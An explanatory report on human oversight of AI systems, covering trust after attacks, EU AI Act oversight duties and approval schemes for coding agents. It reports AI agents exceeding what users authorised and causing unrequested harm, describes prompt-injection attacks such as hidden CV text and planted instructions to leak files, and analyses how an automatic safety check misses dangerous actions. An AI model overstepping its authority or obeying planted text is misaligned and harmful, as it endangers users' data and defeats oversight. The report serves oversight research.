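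Who is most at risk depends on whether risk means failing to tell wrong answers from right ones or trusting wrong answers too much. Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, while those over 65, a small group, trusted them 1.07 points less. The gap was even larger, 1.17 points, among people who began with strong trust in AI, but their trust started so high that they still gave wrong answers an average rating of 4.61 and trusted many of them. Persuading these people that the AI will sometimes be wrong may help more than teaching them to spot errors.

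Fan and colleagues suggest that software should check every citation and figure in an explanation against a reliable source and label those it cannot confirm. They also suggest stating uncertainty more clearly on difficult subjects, but they tested neither measure. Checking citations and figures is the more promising measure because it gives the user a check that does not depend on how well the explanation reads. However, an explanation can cite real sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

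### Whether trust comes back

After an attack ends, the operators' distrust is mistaken and needs correcting. The simplest way to restore trust is for the system to give correct answers for a while. Some of Freel and colleagues' participants described regaining trust this way, including one who went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool" after a first mistake. But others in the military role wrote that one serious error at the start made them want a human check on everything that followed. In the bird experiment, the difference in trust between the groups remained after ten correct answers in a row, though it was only marginally significant.

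The seemingly more encouraging figures in the 2026 study probably don't show that trust recovered. Fan and colleagues report that average trust rose from 4.2 to above 5.8 as runs of good explanations grew to ten, and fell from 4.1 to nearly 2.0 over ten detected attacks. But each participant saw only ten right answers, scattered at random among 40, so almost nobody can have seen ten in a row. The researchers counted an attack as detected if the participant gave a trust rating of 1 to 3, and as undetected if the rating was 5 to 7. The long runs are therefore likely to be runs of low or high ratings from participants who probably tend to rate that way.

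The same study found that one answer had almost no effect on trust in the next, whereas earlier errors affected later reliance in the bird experiment. The results may differ because participants in the 2026 study rated each answer separately, had a new explanation to judge each time, and did not notice many of the errors.

After an error, an explanation or apology is a quicker way to try to restore trust than a long run of correct answers. But Freel and colleagues cite an experiment with a social robot in which explanations did little to repair trust after an error with serious consequences. A more basic problem is that a good explanation can raise trust whether or not the system deserves it. If a fluent account of an error reassures operators, an attacker who controls that account can reassure them too early.

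None of these experiments told people that an attack had ended and then measured whether they relied on the system again. Such a test would be easy to add to the bird experiment. After the five corrupted answers, one group could receive a message that someone had fixed the fault, another could watch the AI classify ten familiar birds, and a third could receive neither. The demonstration seems more likely than the message to produce calibrated trust, because participants could check the AI's answers themselves. However, an attacker could leave the answers about familiar birds uncorrupted, so an organisation would also have to include test cases that the attacker cannot recognise.

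### Does a person in the loop blunt an attack?

The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum for human oversight as a defence against attacks on AI. These attacks usually exploit differences between how a model and a person process the same input. Researchers have altered an image of a turtle so that a classifier labels it a rifle, a mistake no person would make. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign can mislead a self-driving car, but a human driver would still stop. Danks therefore recommends keeping people in or on the loop of military AI so that they can notice when something is wrong and correct it.

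Danks acknowledges limits to this recommendation. Intelligence agencies use AI because they collect more data than people can look at, so often nobody will see the turtle. Some sensors analyse images on the spot and pass on only the unusual ones. By the time a person has doubts, the original image may no longer exist, or there may be no time to look at it. His most serious example is a decision about nuclear weapons, which a person would make using information that AI helped to assemble.

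A 2025 paper by Fan and colleagues offers some support for his argument. In their simulation of ten successive decisions, more attacks did not always do more harm, because after a few errors the simulated person stopped following the AI and decided alone. Accurate human judgment also made attacks less effective. But these results come from a computer model with no human participants. Fan and colleagues assumed that an attack never deceives the person, which is the point in dispute. In the main simulation, they also assumed that the person is right 90% of the time and the AI only 80%. If the AI is normally the better judge, as in the bird experiment, a person who stops following it makes more mistakes.

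The assumption that people see through attacks is often but not always true. Fan and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which altered images misled both machines and people, especially people with little time. Radiologists also missed many of the altered mammograms in the study described earlier.

Danks's turtle is also an unusually easy case for a human reviewer, because everyone knows what a turtle looks like. Faint noise in a photograph of an unfamiliar bird can make an AI misidentify it without changing what a person sees, but someone who can't name the bird has no reason to reject the wrong answer. The same is true of a layperson who can't judge an AI's answer to a medical question. In these cases the attack affects only the AI directly, and the person passes the error on. A human check therefore reduces the effect of an attack only if the reviewer can see the original evidence,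 knows enough to interpret it and has time to do so.

Even then, catching the error has a drawback that Danks does not discuss, because the errors people catch are the most likely to reduce their reliance on the AI afterwards. In the invented example with trusting and wary states, a person who catches one corrupted answer prevents one mistake, then rejects about 0.8 more correct answers over the next ten tasks than they otherwise would. If the person's own answer is wrong half the time on those tasks, this causes 0.4 new mistakes. The check is still worth having, but it prevents a net 0.6 mistakes instead of one. If the distrust lasted much longer, or if the person were worse at the task alone, the check could do more harm than the attack it stopped.

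## The European Union's AI Act: a legal duty of human oversight

In the cases so far, an army, a health service or an airline decided for itself how far people would check the machine. The European Union's AI Act limits that choice. The Act has been in force since August 2024, although many of its duties start later. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, with exceptions for minor tasks. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety laws, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. The Act exempts military systems.

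The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The most relevant parts of the Act are *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 26* on deployers and *Article 15* on accuracy and security. The European Commission publishes the text online.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

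The article then lists five abilities the overseer must have. Suppose a company receives 600 job applications and uses an AI tool to score them and show a recruiter the top 60.

| Ability under Article 14 | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the tool has seen few foreign diplomas, and noticing if it ranks them all low |
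| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a high score isn't in itself a reason to invite someone |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 is a probability or just a place in the queue |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Inviting the applicant in 214th place |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting the tool before it sends out rejections |

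The Act requires the overseer to have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that some of them matter less for its product.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In practice, an overseer needs information, competence, authority and time. The two articles cover the first three but don't mention time. A recruiter who gets twenty seconds per application would have to argue that "support" includes time, or that a check too rushed to find anything is hardly effective oversight.

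The company must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If the company has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the tool and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. It names poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. For example, a job applicant might hide white text on the white page of a CV, telling the screening tool to rank that CV first. The provider must take measures against such attacks where appropriate. It must also state the tool's accuracy in the instructions, though the Act sets no minimum.

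### Conditions for oversight, but no level of automation

None of this determines how much the tool may do. Three designs could all give the recruiter the power to override it:

| Design | Level for rejecting an applicant | What saves a good applicant with a low score |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks all 600, and the recruiter reads every application | 3 | The recruiter disagrees with the ranking |
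| The tool shows the top 60, and the rest are one click away | 3 on paper, close to 7 for the other 540 | The recruiter thinks of clicking |
| The tool rejects the other 540 after two days unless the recruiter objects | 6 | The recruiter objects in time |

The levels come from Sheridan's ten-level scale. Level 10, where the computer ignores the human, is hard to reconcile with Article 14, but most of the lower levels remain possible. The proportionality requirement favours the first design because losing a job opportunity is serious, but it doesn't clearly rule out the others.

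This flexibility has some merit, since the air traffic panel and the NASA team also rejected a single level of automation for every function. But their methods produced a level for each function, which a designer could then dispute. Article 14 leaves that choice to the provider, much as the Pentagon's directive leaves "appropriate" human judgment undefined.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This puts a human in the loop, at level 5 or below. It resembles double reading in breast screening, though the article doesn't say whether the second person may see the first one's verdict. The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false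 match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exemption could remove the protection where people need it most.

Adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reaches the same conclusion for employers in *Employment Spotlight*. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the tool performs a narrow or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished.

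The second design shows why the Commission is right about this. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 600 applicants are suitable and the tool puts 24 of them in the top 60. The recruiter can reject the 36 unsuitable people on the shortlist but never sees the other six suitable applicants. Reading the remaining 540 applications would take 27 hours at three minutes each, and the company bought the tool to avoid that work. Reading a random 60 of them would take three hours and have about an even chance of including at least one of the six. Over ten rounds of hiring, the samples would include six or seven people whom the tool had wrongly passed over, enough to show the company what kind of applicant it misses.

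### New dates and missing guidance

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The main reasons given in the Omnibus are that technical standards were late and so were the national bodies that will supervise and assess compliance.

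Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard can presume that they comply with the requirements it covers. Without one, a provider has to work out for itself what "effectively" overseeing a system involves, and a regulator may later decide that its interpretation was wrong.

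The Commission has published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026. The draft leaves advice on meeting the requirements to later guidelines. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must still issue guidelines on both human oversight and deployers' duties. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced its own guideline on Article 14.

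If a private employer's ranking tool is in use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### The older rule on solely automated decisions

EU data-protection law already limits employers' use of automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

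The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve every decision without looking. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a related loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, and she wanted to know how the agency had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer to her under the rule, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender usually would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

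The same reasoning could apply to the ranking tool. If the recruiter hardly ever looks beyond the top 60, a court might treat the ranking as the decision on the other 540, regardless of the company's procedure. This is uncertain, because SCHUFA passed its score to a separate company and the court did not specify how much reliance counts as "strongly". But the court's test depends on how the decision-maker uses the score, while Article 14 mostly concerns what the overseer is able to do. A company could therefore give its recruiter every ability listed in Article 14 and still have a problem under the GDPR because the recruiter never uses them.

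### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks such laws can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, since they fail to spot an algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. Second, the policies let governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a human involved makes them look safe. The agency and the vendor can then blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

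In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several cases that fit this pattern. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many sent them out without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

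Defenders of the Act can answer part of this criticism by pointing out that Article 14 treats oversight as a further safeguard for risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore can't lawfully sell a bad ranking tool on the grounds that a recruiter will correct it. The duties also fall on companies and public bodies, which makes it harder for them to put all the blame on the recruiter. In the Polish case, a manager who forbade changes would have denied the advisers the authority that Article 26 requires.

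The Act does less to address Green's first point. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily protect anyone from it. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no method for measuring that share, so a provider could meet the list with a training video and an override button.

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. The evidence requirement would suit private employers too. Requiring public approval of every hiring tool would be excessive, but workers' representatives could play a similar role. The Act only requires employers to inform these representatives, and only when the system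 will be used on the company's own workers.

The EDPS describes a compromise by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who would keep human overseers but design the institution on the assumption that they may be biased or wrong. His proposals include rotating overseers, having several people decide together and publishing tests of how well the oversight works. These measures address Green's first point better than awareness training does, because they would expose an overseer who catches no errors.

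### Do people and AI decide better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
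| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. In creative tasks the combination did slightly better, though few experiments covered these and the gain could be due to chance. Results varied widely between experiments.

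A recruiter's corrections to the ranking tool are therefore likely to help if the recruiter judges applicants better than the tool does, and likely to hurt if the tool is the better judge. The invented example with 1,000 decisions showed the same pattern. A legal duty to keep an overseer may thus reduce accuracy most where the AI is best.

The duty may still be justified despite this result. The Act aims to protect health, safety and rights, and a legislator can reasonably accept more small errors in exchange for fewer grave ones. But that requires overseers to catch the grave errors, and the meta-analysis doesn't show whether they do, because it measured average performance.

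The EDPS reports on a newer study in which the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, tested 1,400 professionals who do this kind of work on hiring and lending decisions. Some decided without AI, while others received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

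This is a more serious problem for the Act than the meta-analysis, because human oversight is supposed to prevent harms such as discrimination in hiring. The recruiters and lenders presumably had the competence to reject an unfair recommendation. They either did not recognise it as unfair or did not mind, and the ability to override the system, which Article 14 requires, does not help in either case.

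Having the system explain its output is not a reliable remedy, though it could help with Article 14's requirement to interpret that output correctly. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a machine-learning system. The clinicians chose less accurately when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. Vaccaro and her colleagues also found no clear sign that explanations improved the joint performance of humans and AI.

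### Four conditions from the data-protection supervisor

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The system must give operators a means to intervene. Operators must also have the information to judge its decisions, real freedom to override them, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they want to prevent harm to the people affected.

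The Act covers the first three fairly well but has no equivalent of the fourth. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly can be competent, trained and authorised, and still have a strong incentive to accept the top 60 without reading them. The Joint Research Centre's result suggests that this omission is serious. A law about intentions would be hard to write, but a regulator could look at bonuses and targets, which would have exposed the problem in Robodebt.

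The EDPS also recommends giving operators enough time and auditing how often they follow the system. One such audit, of a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers accepted its rating in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because if the tool was right 95% of the time, the officers may have caught every error or none. An audit needs to measure how often officers accepted wrong ratings.

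Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners at once whether they caught or missed them. An employer could use the same method to measure directly how much a recruiter relies on the ranking tool. It would add invented applications from clearly suitable people, give them low scores and count how many the recruiter selects despite the scores. Of the EDPS's suggestions, this seems the one most worth making compulsory.

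### Distrust after an attack

Article 14 of the Act mentions the danger of "over-relying" on a system but not the danger of relying on it too little. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise treats automation bias in the Act as trusting the output too much. Article 15 requires the system to resist manipulation but does not cover how successful manipulation affects users' trust.

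Suppose several applicants get interviews by hiding text in their CVs that fools the ranking tool. The recruiters find out and the provider fixes the fault, but the recruiters now ignore the ranking and rely on instinct. If the repaired tool was fairer and more accurate than they are, applicants are worse off. Article 14 does not clearly forbid this, and it protects the overseer's power to disregard the output "in any particular situation". The GDPR rule doesn't forbid it either, since it restricts only decisions with too little human involvement. Anti-discrimination law still applies to the recruiters' own choices, but it does not require them to use a better tool.

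The Act requires an overseer to understand a system's "capacities" as well as its limitations, and someone who rejects good output from a repaired system has arguably misunderstood its capacities. A guideline could therefore use this requirement to address unwarranted distrust. Article 26 sets out when a deployer must suspend a risky system but not how to bring it back into use, so the guideline could also recommend showing overseers test results from the repaired version. If the company records each override, it can compare the recruiters' choices with the tool's before and after the attack, and see whether they are still correcting errors or have stopped using the tool.

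## AI agents: which actions need a person's approval

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. If a shop owner asks an agent why the website charges some customers twice, the agent reads the site's code, runs tests, changes a few files and keeps trying until the fault is gone. It can perform all four stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out the action, and may repeat them hundreds of times in one job. Whoever deploys it has to decide which of those actions need a person's approval.

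### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does and illustrates them all with the same request, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a report |
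| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide the work, and the user can edit or take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research and asks for the user's preferences and knowledge; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action |
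| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without involving its user. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. All five versions in the table could use the same model and tools. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a program that can only do sums has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

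This usefully corrects the idea that a better model should automatically get more freedom. But capability is hard to exclude, even from the test that Feng and colleagues propose for finding an agent's level. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then gradually increase user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. Two agents with the same rules about when to ask could get different levels because one is better at the tasks.

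Level 4 leaves the most undecided about which actions need approval. The user reviews only the actions the agent brings to them, so two "approver" agents can differ greatly in what they do without asking. Feng and colleagues list two problems as open questions. An agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential, and a user who has lost interest may approve whatever it asks.

### Ability, permission and reversibility

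*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil, its authors' employer, rates AI agents. Each agent gets one rating from 1 to 5 for what it is able to do and another for what it is allowed to do, much as an employee may be able to do a job alone but still need a manager's signature. The permission rating cannot be higher than the capability rating. Reviewers choose a permission level at which the risk is acceptable, and if even the lowest level is too risky, the agent needs a redesign.

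The company runs two of its agents one level below the highest level they could work at. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could complete the whole job from a general goal (level 4), but it works under a supervisor who approves consequential actions (level 3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (level 3), but it only gives advice (level 2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues present the two cases as evidence that the method manages risk effectively. They report no error rates, so the cases show only that a company can apply the method.

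The first case also shows that a change is reversible in practice only if somebody finds out about it in time. Zheng and colleagues describe the agent's repairs as reversible, yet they restrict the agent because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data without anyone noticing.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate the question of who approves an action from whether anyone can undo it. A person's approval doesn't make a payment any easier to reverse. They rank what an agent can affect on five levels:

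1. It works only with the text it receives.
2. It also uses safe tools on its own system.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

A designer can often move an action from the fifth level to the fourth by having the agent write a draft that takes effect only when someone confirms it. Safin and Balta call this "write staging". They also argue that the less available a person is to correct errors, the less the agent should be able to affect. An agent that scans new laws and posts summaries on an internal page can run alone, because it changes no official record.

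Reversibility depends on the situation as well as the tool. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. They count this as reversible because the recipient can notice a misdirected document. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Both classifications make sense, since a colleague who receives the wrong document can pass it on, but a message can't be taken back once a customer has read it.

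The public body's agent originally needed an expert's approval for each email. As its accuracy improved, the designers dropped that step and now send the expert only the documents that the agent has low confidence in. This saves a great deal of work, but the expert doesn't see errors the agent makes with high confidence.

### An agent that maintains software

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for how much software agents may do alone. They are how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can undo the action, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify the result, and how exposed the agent is to an adversary. Suppose an agent maintains an online shop's software and is technically able to do everything from reading a file to wiping the customer database. The criteria could lead to these choices:

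| Action | User's role | Approval before it takes effect? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the project's files | Observer (5) | No | It changes nothing, but nobody can take back a leaked secret |
| Editing code in a separate copy | Consultant (3) | For the plan, not for each edit | Yes, from the version history |
| Releasing to customers | Approver (4) | Yes | Partly |
| Deleting customer data | Operator (1) | Yes, on a person's explicit order | No, once the backups are gone |

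An agent that had to ask for approval before reading each file would be nearly useless, so the limit should be on which files it can open. An agent that repairs code does not need customers' card details or the passwords to other systems.

Approving each edit to the shop's code would take a lot of attention and give little protection, because the shop can restore any earlier version. The user can help more at the planning stage. For example, they may know that the double charges come from the payment company and that changing the shop's code won't stop them.

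A release is harder to take back. The shop can restore the old version within minutes, but it can't unsend ten thousand wrong invoices. A person should approve each release after reviewing the finished change, and the shop can limit the damage by releasing to 1% of customers first. If a release breaks the website at three in the morning, though, the agent could restore the last working version without waking anybody, because someone has already approved that version and the shop loses orders every hour it is offline.

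The agent can list records that look obsolete, but a person should order their deletion. The safest arrangement is an agent account that cannot permanently delete anything. Write staging would also help, by letting the agent move records to a holding area for thirty days. An ordinary approval would then be enough, because the shop could restore the records.

Releasing has a higher level than editing in the table, even though releasing is riskier, because the five levels measure how much the user takes part in the work and an approver takes part only at certain moments. Feng and colleagues designed the levels for whole agents, so for a single action the last two columns are a better guide than the level.

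Rating an agent as a whole helps a company decide how strictly to govern it, but not which of its actions need a person's approval. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so a good score can't make up for a bad one, whereas it could within each half of NASA's questionnaire. The power to delete data permanently would put the shop's agent in that tier, however harmless the rest of its work, which gives the shop a reason to remove that power.

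### How people use approval

Anthropic's February 2026 study compared how new and experienced users supervise Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. By default, the agent used to ask permission before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. A "turn" is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
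|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, moving from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

That is plausible, but the data don't follow the same people's decisions closely enough to prove it. The study covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, and the figure of over 40% is for those who had reached about 750 sessions. They must have averaged about five sessions a day, and people that keen may have been readier to trust the agent from the start. Interruptions are also weak evidence that users were watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information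 or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones, few enough for a person to examine properly. The figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none.

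Agents can also stop on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

Users approve nearly all permission requests. The approval rate was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). When the agent presented a plan instead, users rejected it 39% of the time. People may think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

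A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless, just as the Spanish police officers' 95% acceptance rate didn't. To find out, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more other requests.

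The testers had no project of their own to lose, so programmers at work might be more careful. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

### An automatic check instead of constant requests

Anthropic's replacement is "auto mode", which it introduced in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions, and in October Anthropic said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

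Auto mode divides actions in much the same way as the online shop example. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A separate AI model reviews riskier actions, including releases and deletions, and blocks those that seem dangerous and that the user hasn't authorised. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow a bad action. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides instead.

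Anthropic ran the same 1,053 dangerous commands through this check. Its published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The check caught 937 commands, or 89%. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total to only 943, so a user who clicks through approval requests adds almost nothing to the check.

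The check did less well when Anthropic tried it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The engineers wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

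In the same test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous and the check caught 89% of them, it would stop about nine dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Pilots would soon stop trusting a cockpit alarm with that record, but here most false alarms make the agent try again and never reach the user.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures do not cover unflagged sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

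A second AI model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem expresses this with a standard formula from research on software reliability:

chance of an undetected error = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors in the same situations where the agent tends to make them. In an invented example, an agent does something dangerous in 5% of its tasks, and the checker misses 10% of the dangerous actions that testers plant evenly across all tasks. If the two weaknesses were unrelated, a dangerous action would go undetected in 0.5% of tasks. But if one task in ten is hard, the agent could err in half of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, while the checker misses 55% of dangerous actions in hard tasks and 5% in easy ones. Both averages stay the same, but a dangerous action now goes undetected in 2.75%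 of tasks, more than five times as many.

Ghanem suggests measuring whether an agent and its checker fail together by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on planted ones. A ratio above 1 means that they do. Anthropic's check missed 17% of the real cases in which Claude overstepped and 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out, a ratio of about three. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so this comparison is only suggestive. Ghanem only hypothesizes that AI models which write, defend and test software fail together, but that possibility is a reason to use a different developer's model as the checker, or to add fixed rules that involve no model.

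Anthropic argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company profits when agents run longer, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its experiment supports the argument for users who click through dozens of requests a day, but provides little evidence about people who get four requests a day, each for something irreversible.

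### Hostile text in what the agent reads

In prompt injection, an adversary puts instructions in a web page, document or customer's message that the agent will read while working. The agent may then follow them instead of its user's request. An applicant who hides instructions in white text in a CV does the same to a ranking tool, but the tool can only produce a wrong ranking, while an agent might send out confidential files.

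The user would have difficulty noticing the attack because they asked for a repair and probably never saw the page with the planted text. They see only another request to run a command, which may look like a normal part of the job. Anthropic's testers approved most plainly dangerous commands, so users are unlikely to do better when an attacker has disguised one.

A limit on permissions can work even if the attacker fools both the agent and the user. If the agent's account can't open the customer database, planted text can't make it copy the contents. Safin and Balta recommend building such limits into the tools themselves, so that a tool rejects any forbidden request from the model. The owner of the online shop might also give fewer permissions to an agent that reads strangers' messages than to one that reads only the shop's own code. But an attack can stay within the limits. If an agent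 is allowed to edit code, planted text could instruct it to add a security flaw, so someone still has to review the change before release.

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test such attacks in July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each on recent Claude models and on GPT-5.6 Sol, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, in its coding agent Codex.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
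|---|---|
| Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| Claude models, auto mode | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so it had almost none left to stop, although Anthropic presents this result as a success for auto mode. The OpenAI results are better evidence that an automatic check helps, because there it stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it. The comparison between the companies is less reliable, because Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI has since released a new version of its review mode. The test also repeated 72 scenarios ten times, which is less informative than running 720 different ones, and a real attacker could keep inventing new ones.

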